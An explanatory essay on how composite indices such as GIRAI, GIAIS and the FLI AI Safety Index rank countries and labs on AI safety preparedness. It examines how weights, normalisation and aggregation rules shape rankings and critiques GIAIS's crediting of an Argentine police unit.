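# Ranking nations and labs on AI safety preparedness with composite indices

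## What composite indices are and what AI preparedness would mean

A composite index combines several indicators that have no common unit into a single score, and usually a ranking. An indicator is one measured item, such as the number of research papers a country produces or whether its government has an AI safety institute. Researchers and international organisations built such indices for competitiveness, technology and sustainable development long before AI became a subject of policy, and a 2006 review counted more than 160. Several organisations now apply the method to AI. Some rank countries by how ready they are to use AI, others by how they govern it or how well they could cope with its dangers, and one grades the companies that build the most capable models.

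Indices can rank the same country very differently. The *Global Index for AI Safety* (GIAIS, 2025) ranks the United States first of 40 countries, with 76.0 points out of 100. The *Global Index on Responsible AI* (GIRAI; Adeleke, Adams et al., 2026) ranks it 27th of 135, behind Norway, Latvia and Chile. GIRAI's longer list explains only part of the gap, because among the 35 countries that appear in both rankings, the United States is still no better than 19th in GIRAI. Norway, which leads GIRAI, is 28th in GIAIS.

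Neither result is necessarily a mistake. GIAIS gave credit for safety research, safety institutes and attendance at international summits, while GIRAI gave it mainly for government policy that protects human rights. But someone who wants to know how well the United States would cope with a serious AI accident gets two different answers. The question is whether either kind of ranking tracks the capacity to prevent and handle harm from AI, and whether publishing it makes governments and companies behave better or worse.

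### Building an index

The standard guide is the *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), written by the OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. It recommends ten steps. The Global Index on Responsible AI (GIRAI) is a good example because its compilers published their arithmetic in full.

Building a composite index begins with defining the concept it will measure. The OECD advises starting from what is desirable to measure rather than from the available data, since "what is badly defined is likely to be badly measured". Adeleke and colleagues, for example, define AI as responsible when the people who design, use and govern it uphold human rights, keep others safe from harm, include everyone and work for the public benefit. They divide responsible AI into five dimensions, including "Trust and Safety".

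The builder then chooses indicators. GIRAI has 38. Local researchers scored 17 of them by looking for laws, strategies and government programmes, and five more by looking at civil society's role. Another 15 come from existing international statistics, and the last covers government misuse of AI. Where nobody collects the data a builder wants, the builder uses a proxy, which is something measurable that should move with the thing of interest.

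Some data will be missing, so the builder must either drop the country or estimate the missing value (imputation). GIRAI's compilers usually used the average for countries in the same region and income group. When they tried zeros instead, most countries' ranks hardly changed, but Palestine and Antigua and Barbuda shifted by ten places or more. At about this stage, the OECD also recommends checking how strongly the indicators are correlated, so that the builder does not count nearly the same thing twice.

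Normalisation then puts the indicators on the same scale, often 0 to 100. A common method gives the lowest country in the sample 0, the highest 100, and the rest scores proportionally in between. A score of 100 therefore means that a country was the best of those measured, which may still not be good enough. That distinction matters more for safety than for something like broadband coverage.

Weighting and aggregation turn the normalised indicators into one number. The builder first scores indicators together in groups called pillars. Within each GIRAI dimension, the pillar for government policy counts for 60%, civil society for 10% and general conditions in the country, such as the rule of law, for 30%. A country with 80 points for policy, 20 for civil society and 50 for conditions in every dimension would get 48 + 2 + 15 = 65. One documented case of the government using AI in a way that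 poses an unacceptable risk to rights would cut that by 4%, to 62.4. Sorting the final scores gives the ranking.

In the remaining steps, the builder recalculates the index under other reasonable choices, traces each total back to the indicators behind it, compares the scores with other measures and decides how to display them. Recalculation produces a rank interval, the range of places a country takes across the versions. Adeleke and colleagues report an interval of 21st to 33rd for the United States.

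### Readiness to use AI and preparedness for harm

"AI preparedness" can mean either adoption readiness or safety preparedness. Adoption readiness is a country's ability to use AI and profit from it. Safety preparedness is the ability of a country, or of a company developing frontier models (a "lab"), to prevent, detect, contain and recover from serious AI harm.

The clearest measure of adoption readiness is the International Monetary Fund's *AI Preparedness Index (AIPI)*. It covers 174 countries as of 2023, and its indicators include fixed telephone lines, the reliability of the post and the average tariff rate. These are sensible indicators of whether a country will miss out on AI, but they have little to do with whether it could contain a dangerous system. The IMF is open about this focus on adoption and advises against using the index for ranking.

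Oxford Insights, a UK-based agency, publishes the Government AI Readiness Index, which covers 195 countries and ranks the United States first. In the 2025 edition, Iida, Rahim and colleagues (2026) ask how far a government can "harness AI to benefit the public". One of their six pillars, Resilience, includes monitoring and preparing for new risks to national security. This pillar counts toward the same total as computing infrastructure and the maturity of the AI industry, so the overall rank mixes adoption with safety.

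GIRAI, from the Global Center on AI Governance, a think tank based in South Africa, ranks countries on rights-based governance, which covers much besides safety, including gender equality, retraining and public procurement. GIAIS is the only one of these country rankings that is explicitly about safety preparedness. Yi Zeng, dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, signed its foreword. The main index for labs is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), an American-style report card from a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. Seven outside experts, including Zeng, graded nine companies in its July 2026 edition. Anthropic came first with a C+ and Mistral last with an F.

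A competent civil service and secure computer networks help with both adoption readiness and safety preparedness. But a country that moves AI quickly into its hospitals, banks and power grid also has more to protect. A high adoption score might therefore go with greater exposure to harm, in which case a reader who took "AI-ready" to mean "safe" would be wrong.

### Why preparedness is hard to measure

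Preparedness can be observed only when an event tests it. Trade and schooling produce records every year, but two countries can have equally quiet years with AI even if only one of them would manage a crisis well. The IMF also points out that nobody yet knows which institutions an economy will need to integrate AI. The same uncertainty surely applies to safety, because the most serious accidents people worry about have not happened.

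Counting past incidents does not solve this problem. In GIAIS, a country's score on AI safety incidents falls as its recorded problems rise. A country with few recorded problems may be well protected, but it may equally use little AI or have a press that reports little. Adeleke and colleagues acknowledge a similar weakness in their evidence on government misuse of AI, which depends on public documentation and so may be sparse where civil society is weak.

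Index builders therefore rely on signs of preparedness. It helps to distinguish signs of commitment on paper, of resources and institutions, and of performance under stress. In fire protection, a city's fire code is a commitment, its engines, hydrants and trained crews are resources and institutions, and putting out a fire quickly is performance. Each makes the next more likely but doesn't guarantee it.

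The same distinctions apply to AI. A law that requires developers to report dangerous incidents is preparedness on paper, and an agency with enough staff to read those reports is a resource. Performance is whether the agency acts in time when a serious incident is reported, which is hard to judge without a real emergency or a realistic test.

The Global Center on AI Governance's *Artificial intelligence (AI) is Advancing Faster Than Governments Can Protect People*, the press release for GIRAI's second edition, reports evidence of implementation in only 55% of the cases where a country had an active policy framework. Implementation here means programmes, institutions and similar activity, and Adeleke and colleagues state that GIRAI does not directly assess whether governance measures achieve their aims.

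Written commitments can also change. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided earlier pledges to pause development if their models approached certain red lines. An indicator that credited such a pledge would have recorded a real commitment, but not one that anyone could count on in a crisis.

The OECD illustrates the general point with an index of innovation, where research spending is an input and new products are an output. Anyone measuring innovation performance should leave the spending out or divide by it. Builders of a preparedness index can't easily follow that advice, because there is so little output to observe. Inputs may be the best evidence available, which is a reason to use them, but the index's name should then make clear that it measures inputs.

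### The dispute over adding indicators up

Statisticians disagree about whether to combine even good indicators into a single figure. The OECD handbook, quoting a 2004 account by Sharpe, describes two camps. Aggregators believe that a summary figure can capture something real and that it draws the attention of the media and, through them, policy makers. Non-aggregators would publish only a well-chosen set of indicators, because they regard the weights used to combine them as arbitrary.

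Critics object to the weights in a composite index because its builder has to choose them. Gross domestic product (GDP) also adds unlike things together, such as haircuts and steel, but market prices supply its weights. No market sets the relative value of an AI safety law and a hundred research papers. The imaginary country that scored 65 above would score 50 if its three pillars counted equally, and nothing about the country determines which score is correct. On the strictest view, the total is therefore statistically meaningless. Other commentators whom the OECD quotes say more mildly that official statisticians resent "a single number of dubious significance".

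Defenders of aggregation can fairly reply that a government deciding where to spend money weighs safeguards against each other whether or not it writes the weights down, and that an index at least lets critics see them. The objection is also weaker than it may seem, because if one country is ahead of another on every pillar, no set of positive weights in an ordinary average will reverse their order. How arbitrary a ranking is depends on how often that happens, which can only be determined by recalculating the ranking with different weights.

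Indices also have practical benefits, the first of which is that they attract attention. In *+14 spots in a year* (2025), Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation celebrated the country's climb to 40th in the Oxford Insights index. A ministry is unlikely to issue an announcement about a table of 69 separate indicators. A common framework also lets a government compare its record with its neighbours', though this benefit is easy to overrate. Oxford Insights changed both its central question and its framework in 2025, so some of Ukraine's 14-place rise may come from the new method.

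A third argument is that indices press companies to disclose their practices. The Future of Life Institute says it wants to create reputational pressure by making companies' safety practices visible and comparable. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) presented it as a win for transparency that five leading companies had taken part in the institute's survey for the first time. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that five of nine companies completed the next survey. The four that did not reply, Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, hold the bottom four places in the ranking. Companies with little to show may choose not to reply, or they may score lower because graders have less to credit. The pressure seems to work best on companies that already do fairly well.

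Some supporters defend indices as a way to reveal gaps rather than rank countries, a position taken in the World Economic Forum's *Turning measurement into momentum so agile governance can keep pace with AI* (2025). Zeng's foreword to the *Global Index for AI Safety* also says the index is not meant to sort countries into paragons and laggards, although a bar chart a few pages later lists all 40 in order. This defence supports much of the non-aggregators' case, because gaps appear in the separate indicators and the total can hide them.

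### What a meaningful ranking requires

The OECD judges a composite index by its fitness for purpose. For a ranking of safety preparedness that comes to five requirements.

An index must measure what it is named for, a property called construct validity. An index of safety preparedness should consist of factors relevant to preventing and handling harm, and wealth or research output should not substitute for them. The ranking must also stay largely the same under reasonable changes of method. If such changes can move a country anywhere from 10th to 40th, its published rank reflects the builder's choices more than the country's preparedness.

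Separate measures of the same thing should agree (convergent validity). GIAIS and GIRAI disagree about the United States, but they measure different things, so the disagreement alone does not discredit either. Agreement also has to be interpreted carefully, because indices can share sources or reuse each other's scores. GIAIS and GIRAI both use the International Telecommunication Union's cybersecurity index, and GIAIS took its scores for companies' existential safety strategies from the Future of Life Institute's 2024 grades.

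Predictive validity means that scores taken beforehand forecast later results. For preparedness, it is the most telling of the five, because the point of being prepared is to cope with the event. There has not yet been a large-scale test of this kind for AI, but there has been one for pandemic preparedness. The Global Health Security (GHS) Index scored countries in October 2019, a few months before COVID-19 spread around the world.

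Finally, publishing the index should not make its indicators less reliable. Rankings can change the behaviour of those they rank, an effect researchers call reactivity, and the change can be good or bad. A government that hires inspectors to improve its score becomes better prepared. But if a government can gain as many points by copying another country's AI strategy, the indicator becomes a less reliable measure of preparedness.

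## What weights and aggregation rules do to a ranking

Most composite indices are weighted arithmetic means. Suppose a country scores x₁ on the first pillar, x₂ on the second and so on, and the builder chooses weights w₁, w₂ and so on that add up to 1. The country's total is then

y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Builders usually choose the weights by asking how important each pillar is, although weights in this formula do not express importance. In a method called budget allocation, for example, experts divide 100 tokens among the pillars, giving more to those they consider more important.

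### Weights as exchange rates

In an arithmetic mean, the ratio of two pillars' weights sets the rate at which a country can trade points on one for points on the other. A country that loses one point on pillar j needs wⱼ/wₖ extra points on pillar k to keep the same total, however high or low its scores are. Under GIRAI's weights of 60% for policy, 30% for general conditions and 10% for civil society, a country can make up for one lost point on policy with two points on conditions or six on civil society.

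Munda and Nardo (2005), in *Constructing Consistent Composite Indicators*, prove that weights in a linear formula can only be exchange rates between indicators. They conclude that most composite indices are theoretically inconsistent, because builders choose weights to measure importance and then use them as exchange rates. Unlike importance, an exchange rate depends on the units in which the indicators are measured.

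Their example is a sustainability index in which one percentage point of protected species is worth €100 million of GDP. The builder scales GDP by dividing it by the highest value in the sample. If the highest GDP is €100 billion, €100 million becomes 0.001 on the new scale. If the builder uses GDP per person instead, the same trade-off is €100 and the highest value is €32,000, so the €100 becomes about 0.003. The ratio of the weights therefore has to change by a factor of about three to keep the same trade-off between species and GDP.

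To be consistent, an index builder would have to ask experts about trade-offs between pillars instead of their importance. The builder would present two countries that differ on only two pillars and adjust one score until the expert considered the countries equally good. With n pillars, n − 1 such comparisons are enough to calculate all the weights. Munda and Nardo admit that this is much harder than asking about importance. Few people could say how many points of incident reporting would make up for ten lost points of cybersecurity, but any weighted mean of the two implies an answer, even if its builder never considered the question.

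### Nominal and effective weights

The nominal weight that an index's builder declares for an indicator can be very different from its effective weight, which is how much the indicator contributes to differences in the final score.

Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2013), in *Ratings and rankings*, measured effective weight with the correlation ratio, which the statistician Karl Pearson introduced in 1905:

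Sᵢ = V(E(y | xᵢ)) / V(y)

Here V is the variance and E(y | xᵢ) is the average total among countries with a given score on indicator i. To estimate the ratio, one plots the totals against the indicator, fits a smooth curve and divides the variance along the curve by the variance of the totals. A ratio of 0.8 means holding the indicator fixed would reduce the variance of the totals by 80% on average. If the curve is a straight line, the ratio is the squared correlation between the indicator and the total. The ratios can add up to more than 1 when indicators are correlated, because some of the same variance is counted in more than one ratio.

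A score's effective weight can differ from its nominal weight because of differences in variance and correlations between scores. Paruolo and colleagues imagine a university dean who averages scores for publications, teaching and administration with equal weights. In their first case, the scores are uncorrelated, but publications have seven times the variance of each of the others. Publications then account for 78% of the variance in the total, and teaching and administration for 11% each. (The paper prints 1.6% for each of these two, but its own formula gives 11%.) In the second case, all three have the same variance, but teaching and administration have a correlation of 0.7. Teaching and administration then account for 66% each and publications for only 23%, with the shares summing to more than 100% because the correlated scores overlap. By this measure, the equal weights favour teaching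 over publications by almost three to one.

The second case matters for any index that mixes safety with general development. Suppose such an index has six equally weighted pillars with the same variance. Five rise with national wealth and have correlations of 0.7 with each other, while the sixth, safety, is uncorrelated with them. The ratio is then 0.72 for each of the five and 0.05 for safety. Safety has a sixth of the weight, but the ranking contains almost no information about it.

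Real indices show similar gaps. The table gives results for the United Nations' 2009 Human Development Index (HDI), across 142 countries, and the 2008 *Times Higher Education Supplement* university ranking, across 400 universities. The last column rescales the ratios so that they add up to 100% within each index.

| Indicator | Nominal weight | Correlation ratio | Share of influence |
|---|---|---|---|
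| **HDI 2009** | | | |
| Life expectancy | 33% | 0.80 | 25% |
| Adult literacy | 22% | 0.78 | 24% |
| School enrolment | 11% | 0.81 | 25% |
| GDP per person | 33% | 0.84 | 26% |
| **Times Higher Education 2008** | | | |
| Academics' opinion | 40% | 0.81 | 36% |
| Employers' opinion | 10% | 0.54 | 24% |
| Staff per student | 20% | 0.21 | 9% |
| Citations per staff member | 20% | 0.38 | 17% |
| International staff | 5% | 0.12 | 5% |
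| International students | 5% | 0.16 | 7% |

In the HDI, enrolment had a third of life expectancy's nominal weight but the same influence. The four indicators correlated with each other at 0.70 to 0.81, so they put countries in roughly the same order, and Paruolo and colleagues call the weights "little more than cosmetic". In the *Times Higher Education* ranking, the influence of employers' opinion was more than twice its declared weight, and that of the only teaching indicator was less than half its declared weight. Influence was closer to the declared weights in the Shanghai ranking of 503 universities, where the weights were either 10% or 20% and the shares of influence ranged only from 14% to 19%.

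The Sustainable Society Index had the worst mismatch of the six indices examined. Two of its pillars, "sustainable use of resources" and "sustainable world", each had a weight of two sevenths, but the ratio was 0.64 for the first and 0.06 for the second. Some pillars were strongly negatively correlated, so countries that did well on one tended to do badly on another, and the differences cancelled out in the total.

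Paruolo and colleagues tried to fix this by choosing better weights for five of the indices, but in four of them no set of positive weights would produce the declared importance. *Purely analytic composites* (Beauducel and Kock, 2026) offers a formula that always produces it, by multiplying the standardised indicators by the inverse of their correlation matrix before applying the weights. In simulated data with five indicators, this composite kept the intended ratios of influence however unequal the correlations became, while an ordinary weighted sum did not. But for standardised indicators the formula gives the same solution that Paruolo and colleagues found, so it can also require negative weights. A country would then lose points by improving on the indicators with negative weights, which no government would accept in a ranking of AI safety.

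*Weights and importance in composite indicators* (Becker, Saisana and colleagues, 2017) splits an indicator's correlation ratio into a part due to the indicator itself and a part due to its correlation with other indicators. If nearly all of the ratio comes from correlation, changing the indicator's weight will hardly affect the result. The paper treats a negative correlated part as a conceptual problem with the indicator. For the Sustainable Society Index, the conclusion was that the builders should present the indicators side by side and not add them up.

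A gap between nominal and effective weight is not always a mistake. If a government raises only school enrolment, its score rises by only as much as the nominal weight of 11% allows. The effective weight is more useful to a reader who wants to know what separates the top of the finished ranking from the bottom. Paruolo and colleagues suggest that it could also help a country choose where to improve, but that seems right only if the other indicators would improve along with the chosen one.

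### Normalisation as hidden weighting

Under min-max scaling, the builder converts a raw value X into a score of

100 × (X − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

One raw unit is therefore worth more points when the range between the lowest and highest country is narrow. Suppose the share of power stations with a backup control system runs from 90% to 95% across countries, while the share of AI developers that undergo a safety audit runs from 0% to 100%. One percentage point of backup systems becomes 20 points on the common scale, while one percentage point of audits becomes one point. With equal nominal weights, a trivial difference of one percentage point in backup systems counts as much as a large difference of 20 percentage points in audits.

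The range also depends on which countries are in the sample, so adding a country can reverse the order of two others. In this invented example, the index is the plain average of two scaled indicators: the number of AI safety inspectors and the percentage of developers audited.

| Country | Inspectors | Audited | Index without T | Index with T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 20 | 60% | (100 + 60) / 2 = 80 | (20 + 60) / 2 = 40 |
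| Q | 10 | 100% | (50 + 100) / 2 = 75 | (10 + 100) / 2 = 55 |
| R | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| T | 100 | 50% | – | (100 + 50) / 2 = 75 |

P ranks above Q until T, which has 100 inspectors, joins the index. P's ten extra inspectors added 50 points to its scaled indicator before T joined but add only 10 afterwards, so Q overtakes P even though neither country has changed.

Builders can prevent this by fixing the minimum and maximum in advance. Fixed limits also make scores comparable from year to year, but choosing them is another way of choosing weights. With limits of 0% and 100% for backup systems, all the countries would score between 90 and 95 and the indicator would hardly count. *A sensitivity analysis of composite indicators* (Kelemen, Szabó and colleagues, 2024) reports remarkable changes in the rankings of the Environmental Performance Index and the EU's Digital Economy and Society Index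 when only these limits are changed. It lists 15 more indices that use the same kind of limits.

The main alternative is standardisation, which subtracts an indicator's average from each score and divides by the standard deviation, so that every indicator has the same variance. This removes the distortion from unequal spread but not the distortion from correlation between indicators, and Paruolo and colleagues warn that it may work badly when a few countries have extreme values. The averages and standard deviations also change whenever the sample does.

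### Are equal weights neutral?

Many builders make all the weights equal to avoid arguing about them, but this is still a judgment about how much each pillar matters. Equal weights make one point on any pillar worth exactly one point on any other, and few people would choose that rate if asked directly.

When all indicators are weighted equally, the topics with the most indicators count most. *Nation-based peer assessment of Europe's Sustainable Development Goal performance* describes an index with 166 equally weighted indicators, 57 of them about the environment, so the environment has a weight of 34%. Similarly, an AI index with ten indicators of government strategy and two of emergency response would give strategy five times the weight of emergency response. Splitting one strategy indicator into three would raise the weight of strategy further, even if nobody had decided that it mattered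 more.

Defenders reply that equal weights are at least transparent. Anyone can check the arithmetic, and nobody can accuse the builder of adjusting the weights to put a favoured country first. The paper on the Sustainable Development Goals also argues that unequal weights would introduce subjective bias and contradict the United Nations' view of the goals as indivisible. Equal weights sometimes work as intended. Paruolo and colleagues found ratios of 0.84, 0.87 and 0.90 for the three equally weighted pillars of the 2010 HDI.

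Transparency is a good reason to prefer equal weights to secret ones, but not to published unequal ones. In *Step 5*, part of a training course from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Kovacic says that no weighting scheme suits every case and describes an index as its builder's own product. It seems more honest to present any set of weights this way.

Deriving the weights from the data also involves judgement. *Conditions and methods for creating composite indices of sustainable and inclusive wellbeing* (da Silva Vieira, Biggeri and colleagues, 2026) tested two such methods on ten fictitious countries. Principal component analysis, which gives the most weight to indicators that vary together, gave first place to a country with the worst score on both environmental indicators. The "benefit of the doubt" method, which gives each country the weights that maximise its score, put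 a country with the worst health, education and income in a tie for first place.

### Five ways to combine the pillars

The builder of an index has to choose a rule for combining the pillars as well as their weights. Suppose two countries are scored on AI law, technical expertise and emergency response. Country A scores 90, 90 and 10, and country B scores 60 on all three.

The arithmetic mean adds the scores and divides by their number. A gets 190/3 = 63.3 and B gets 60, so A is ahead.

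The geometric mean multiplies the n scores and takes the nth root. A gets the cube root of 90 × 90 × 10, which is 43.3, and B still gets 60. The rate at which one score offsets another now depends on the scores. For A, one more point on emergency response raises the mean as much as nine more points on law, because 90/10 = 9.

The minimum is simply the lowest score, so A gets 10 and B gets 60.

The Borda count uses only the order of countries on each pillar. With n countries, the best on a pillar gets n − 1 points, the next gets n − 2, and so on down to 0. The builder then adds up each country's points across the pillars. A gets 2 points and B gets 1.

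The Copeland rule compares countries in pairs. One country beats another if it is better on more pillars, and a country's score is the number of countries it beats minus the number that beat it. A is better than B on two pillars out of three, so A gets 1 and B gets −1.

The two rules that use only order agree when A and B are the only countries, but they can disagree when more countries join. Suppose we add country C, with 50 on every pillar, and country D, with 40. Each country now receives between 0 and 3 Borda points per pillar. A gets 3 + 3 + 0 = 6 and B gets 2 + 2 + 3 = 7, so B moves ahead, even though C and D score below B on every pillar. Under the Copeland rule, A still wins because it beats each of the other three on law and expertise.

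| Rule | A (90, 90, 10) | B (60, 60, 60) | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 63.3 | 60 | A |
| Geometric mean | 43.3 | 60 | B |
| Minimum | 10 | 60 | B |
| Borda count, two countries | 2 | 1 | A |
| Borda count, four countries | 6 | 7 | B |
| Copeland rule, two countries | 1 | −1 | A |
| Copeland rule, four countries | 3 | 1 | A |

The first three rules are all forms of the generalised mean. The builder raises each score to a power p, averages the results and takes the pth root. This gives the arithmetic mean when p = 1, approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0, and approaches the minimum as p falls without limit. Lowering p reduces compensation, which is the extent to which a high score on one pillar can make up for a low score on another. A stays ahead of B only while p is above about 0.8, so a fairly small reduction from p = 1 puts B ahead.

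Pairwise comparison suits an index whose weights are meant to express importance. *Weights and importance in linear aggregation* (Saltelli, Saisana and Paruolo, 2011) explains a method that goes back to the eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet. For each pair of countries, an indicator's whole weight goes to the country that is better on it, however small the lead. The weights then measure importance, and the builder does not need to normalise the indicators. Munda and Nardo argue that anyone who wants weights to have this meaning must use a rule of this kind.

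Such rules ignore how bad a weakness is, which is a drawback for safety. A would do just as well against B with a score of 10 on emergency response as with a score of 59. In da Silva Vieira and colleagues' test, the Copeland rule ranked the country with the worst environmental scores sixth, while most rules that use the size of the scores ranked it ninth or tenth.

Min-max scaling creates a problem for the geometric mean because it gives the lowest country on each pillar a 0, and a single 0 makes that country's overall score 0. A country could be the lowest of 40 on one pillar and still be adequate on it, but it would tie for last place overall.

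The aggregation rule matters most for countries with uneven pillar scores, like A. Da Silva Vieira and colleagues compared 17 methods, including the arithmetic mean. Of the other 16, 13 gave rankings that correlated with the arithmetic mean's ranking at 0.88 to 0.99. Changing the weights moved countries about as much as changing the rule. We can't tell from ten invented countries how large these effects would be in real data, but the results suggest looking first at countries with one very low pillar.

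### When strengths can make up for weaknesses

Whether A or B is better prepared depends on how the safeguards work together. If each score is the percentage chance that a safeguard works in an emergency, the safeguards fail independently, and all three have to work, then A avoids disaster with a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 8.1%, and B with a probability of 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 21.6%, so B is much safer. The arithmetic mean wrongly ranks A higher, but the geometric mean ranks them correctly because it is the cube root of the same product.

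Now suppose that any one safeguard is enough to prevent a disaster. A suffers a disaster only if all three fail, which has a probability of 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.9%. For B, the probability is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 6.4%. A is safer, but both the geometric mean and the minimum rank B higher.

AI safety includes both situations. A law that requires companies to report incidents, staff who read the reports and the legal power to shut a system down form a chain, and a country that lacks one of them gets little from the other two. On the other hand, a company's own testers, a government institute and outside researchers may each be able to find the same dangerous flaw. If one group finds it in time, it may not matter that the other two were weak. (Backups are less valuable than the calculation suggests if they share a blind spot, for example because all three groups use the same test.)

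This suggests averaging the scores of safeguards that can replace each other and using a stricter rule across those that cannot. Da Silva Vieira and colleagues recommend the same for indices of wellbeing. The index's builder must then say which safeguards are substitutes. That is a claim about how accidents happen, and safety experts can dispute it on the evidence.

Using the minimum is probably too strict for most purposes, even across essential safeguards. A government's score rises only when its weakest pillar improves, and if the data for that pillar are poor, the whole rank rests on poor data. A less strict option is a veto, which caps the total score of any country that falls below a set level on an essential pillar. Da Silva Vieira and colleagues advise giving such a country the lowest score rather than removing it from the ranking, because a country that expected to do badly might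 prefer to be left out.

A deduction, such as GIRAI's 4% for government misuse of AI, is weaker than a veto. A country that it lowers from 65 points to 62.4 could recover the 2.6 points by scoring about 4.5 points higher on policy in every dimension.

### Dominance

One country dominates another if it scores at least as high on every pillar and higher on at least one. An arithmetic mean with positive weights always ranks the dominant country higher. The difference between the two totals is the sum of each pillar's gap times its weight, and since no gap is negative and at least one is positive, that sum is positive.

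A dominant country also stays ahead under most of the other choices in this section. Stretching or compressing a pillar's scale cannot put it behind, as long as higher scores stay higher. It also leads under the geometric mean (if all scores are above zero), the Borda count and the Copeland rule. Under the minimum, the worst it can do is tie. People who disagree completely about weights can therefore still agree that the dominant country did better on what was measured.

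Dominance depends on what the builder measured. Adding a pillar can break it, and so can changing the weights inside a pillar, since pillar scores are usually weighted averages themselves. A lead of half a point may also be just measurement error.

Dominance becomes rarer as an index adds pillars. If the pillars were unrelated, one country in a pair would dominate the other in a quarter of cases with three pillars, and in one case in 32 with six, the number in the Oxford Insights index. Dominance is more common when pillars are correlated, which also helps explain why the weights in the 2009 HDI mattered so little, and why weights matter more in an index whose pillars capture different things.

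Where neither country dominates, a builder can calculate which weights would reverse the order. Under the arithmetic mean, A and B tie when emergency response has a weight of 37.5%, however the builder divides the rest between law and expertise. Equal weighting gives emergency response 33.3%, so someone who considered it only slightly more important than the other two would rank B first.

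## What national AI indices count

Even a perfectly weighted index would mislead if it measured the wrong things. Portulans Institute's *The state of the art of existing AI indexes* (2025) sorts most AI indices into two groups: those that measure a country's capacity to develop and adopt AI, through factors such as research output, skills and digital infrastructure, and those that measure governance, ethics and democratic values. Safety preparedness, which GIAIS sets out to measure, doesn't fit neatly into either group.

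### The six pillars of GIAIS

Yi Zeng and colleagues at several Beijing institutes released the *Global Index for AI Safety* in February 2025. The index has six pillars divided into 12 dimensions, and its scores range from 15.8 points, for Peru, to 76.0.

| Pillar | What raises a country's score | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Governance environment | Strong cybersecurity, few recorded AI incidents | International Telecommunication Union, OECD incident monitor |
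| National institutions | An AI safety institute, network, laboratory or consortium | Survey of public information |
| Governance instruments | Laws on AI safety, technical and policy frameworks | Survey of public information |
| Research status | Papers and patents on AI safety | Computer science and patent databases |
| International participation | Taking part in ten declarations, commitments and meetings | Lists of participants |
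| Existential safety preemption | Government and company strategies against existential risk | Compilers' own assessment, Future of Life Institute grades |

Laws, frameworks and declarations are commitments on paper, while institutes and researchers are resources. Only the incident count comes close to measuring performance, and it is unreliable. None of the 12 dimensions specifically covers whether a government could order a company to shut down a dangerous system or has ever rehearsed an AI emergency.

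The compilers do not state how much each pillar counts. They give weights only within the last pillar, 60% for government and 40% for industry. But GIAIS shares a framework with a family of indices, and *AI Governance InternationaL Evaluation Index (AGILE Index) 2025* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2025) takes a plain average of the pillar scores. If GIAIS does the same, each of its pillars is worth up to 16.7 points.

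A single pillar could lift a country from the bottom of the table to 13th place, because most of the scores are close together. Only four points separate 13th place (27.9) from 26th (23.9), and 12.1 points separate 13th from 40th.

The institutions pillar appears particularly influential. GIAIS lists nine countries with a national AI safety institution, and eight of them hold the top eight places. The next three are Germany, Australia and Saudi Arabia, the only countries without such an institution that have both a law and a framework on the index's list. Two yes-or-no questions are therefore enough to identify the top 11 countries, though not their order.

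A country can also earn credit twice for having an institute. One of the ten activities in the participation pillar is the first meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, in November 2024. Eight of the 40 countries took part, and seven of those eight also have an institution on the list.

### Argentina's police unit

Argentina is the ninth country with an institution and ranks 13th, just ahead of Italy and India. GIAIS credits it with no AI safety law or framework and none of the ten international activities. Its only credit is for the Unidad de Inteligencia Artificial Aplicada a la Seguridad (UIAAS), which the index translates as the "Artificial Intelligence Unit for Security".

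The UIAAS is a police unit. Ministerio de Seguridad's *Resolución 710/2024* (2024), the order that created it, gives it the mission of using AI to prevent, detect, investigate and prosecute crime. Its tasks include patrolling social media, searching live camera footage for wanted people with facial recognition, and using machine learning on historical crime data to predict crimes. One of its 11 functions, detecting threats to computer networks, is related to AI safety in a broad sense, but none involves testing AI models or making them safer.

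The head of the Argentine ministry's cybercrime directorate said the unit was meant to improve procedures the police already used, according to La Nación's *Cómo funcionará la plataforma de ciberpatrullaje que anunció Patricia Bullrich* (2024). Even the government announcement that GIAIS cites as its source for the unit is about new tools against cybercrime. The mistake most likely came from the word *seguridad*, which, like the Chinese *anquan*, means both safety and security.

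If the unit earned Argentina all 16.7 points of the institutions pillar, removing it would leave the country with 11.2 points, in last place behind Peru. If it earned half, removing it would leave 19.6 points, about the same as Colombia, which is 35th. Losing just over four points would move Argentina from 13th to 26th. The exact effect depends on pillar weights that the compilers don't give, but on any plausible weights Argentina holds its position because of a unit unrelated to the pillar's subject.

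The unit would be weak evidence of capacity even in an index of policing. The resolution states that creating the unit involves no budget spending. Amnesty International's *Estado de vigilancia* (2026) notes that the resolution mentions neither external oversight nor human rights impact assessments. In June 2025, the ministry told Amnesty that it was still drafting the unit's rules. In February 2026, it said that four of the five federal forces had no active systems connected with the unit. However, the ministry has bought surveillance technology, including facial recognition software from Clearview AI, and the directorate that houses the unit took part in some of the purchases.

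Argentina's AI security unit was not a sign that the government wanted to regulate AI, either. The Buenos Aires Herald's *Argentina goes Minority Report with new AI security unit* quotes Demian Reidel, President Javier Milei's chief adviser, on proposals then before Congress: "No stupid regulation is going to pass."

### What the existence of an institution shows

The Argentine entry would be easy to correct, but GIAIS would still give only each institution's name and date of establishment or announcement, not its budget, staff or legal powers. The French entry is an "AI evaluation center", which the index describes elsewhere as an agreement between two public bodies that aimed to set up an evaluation programme. Canada and South Korea had opened their institutes less than three months before the index came out. These may all be good institutions, but the list doesn't show which of them could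 find a dangerous flaw in a new model or make a company fix it.

Institutions can also change while continuing to exist. By June 2025, the United States had renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) described the centre's future as uncertain and the administration as more interested in AI's opportunities than in its safety. An indicator that records only whether an institution exists would have the same value before and after the change.

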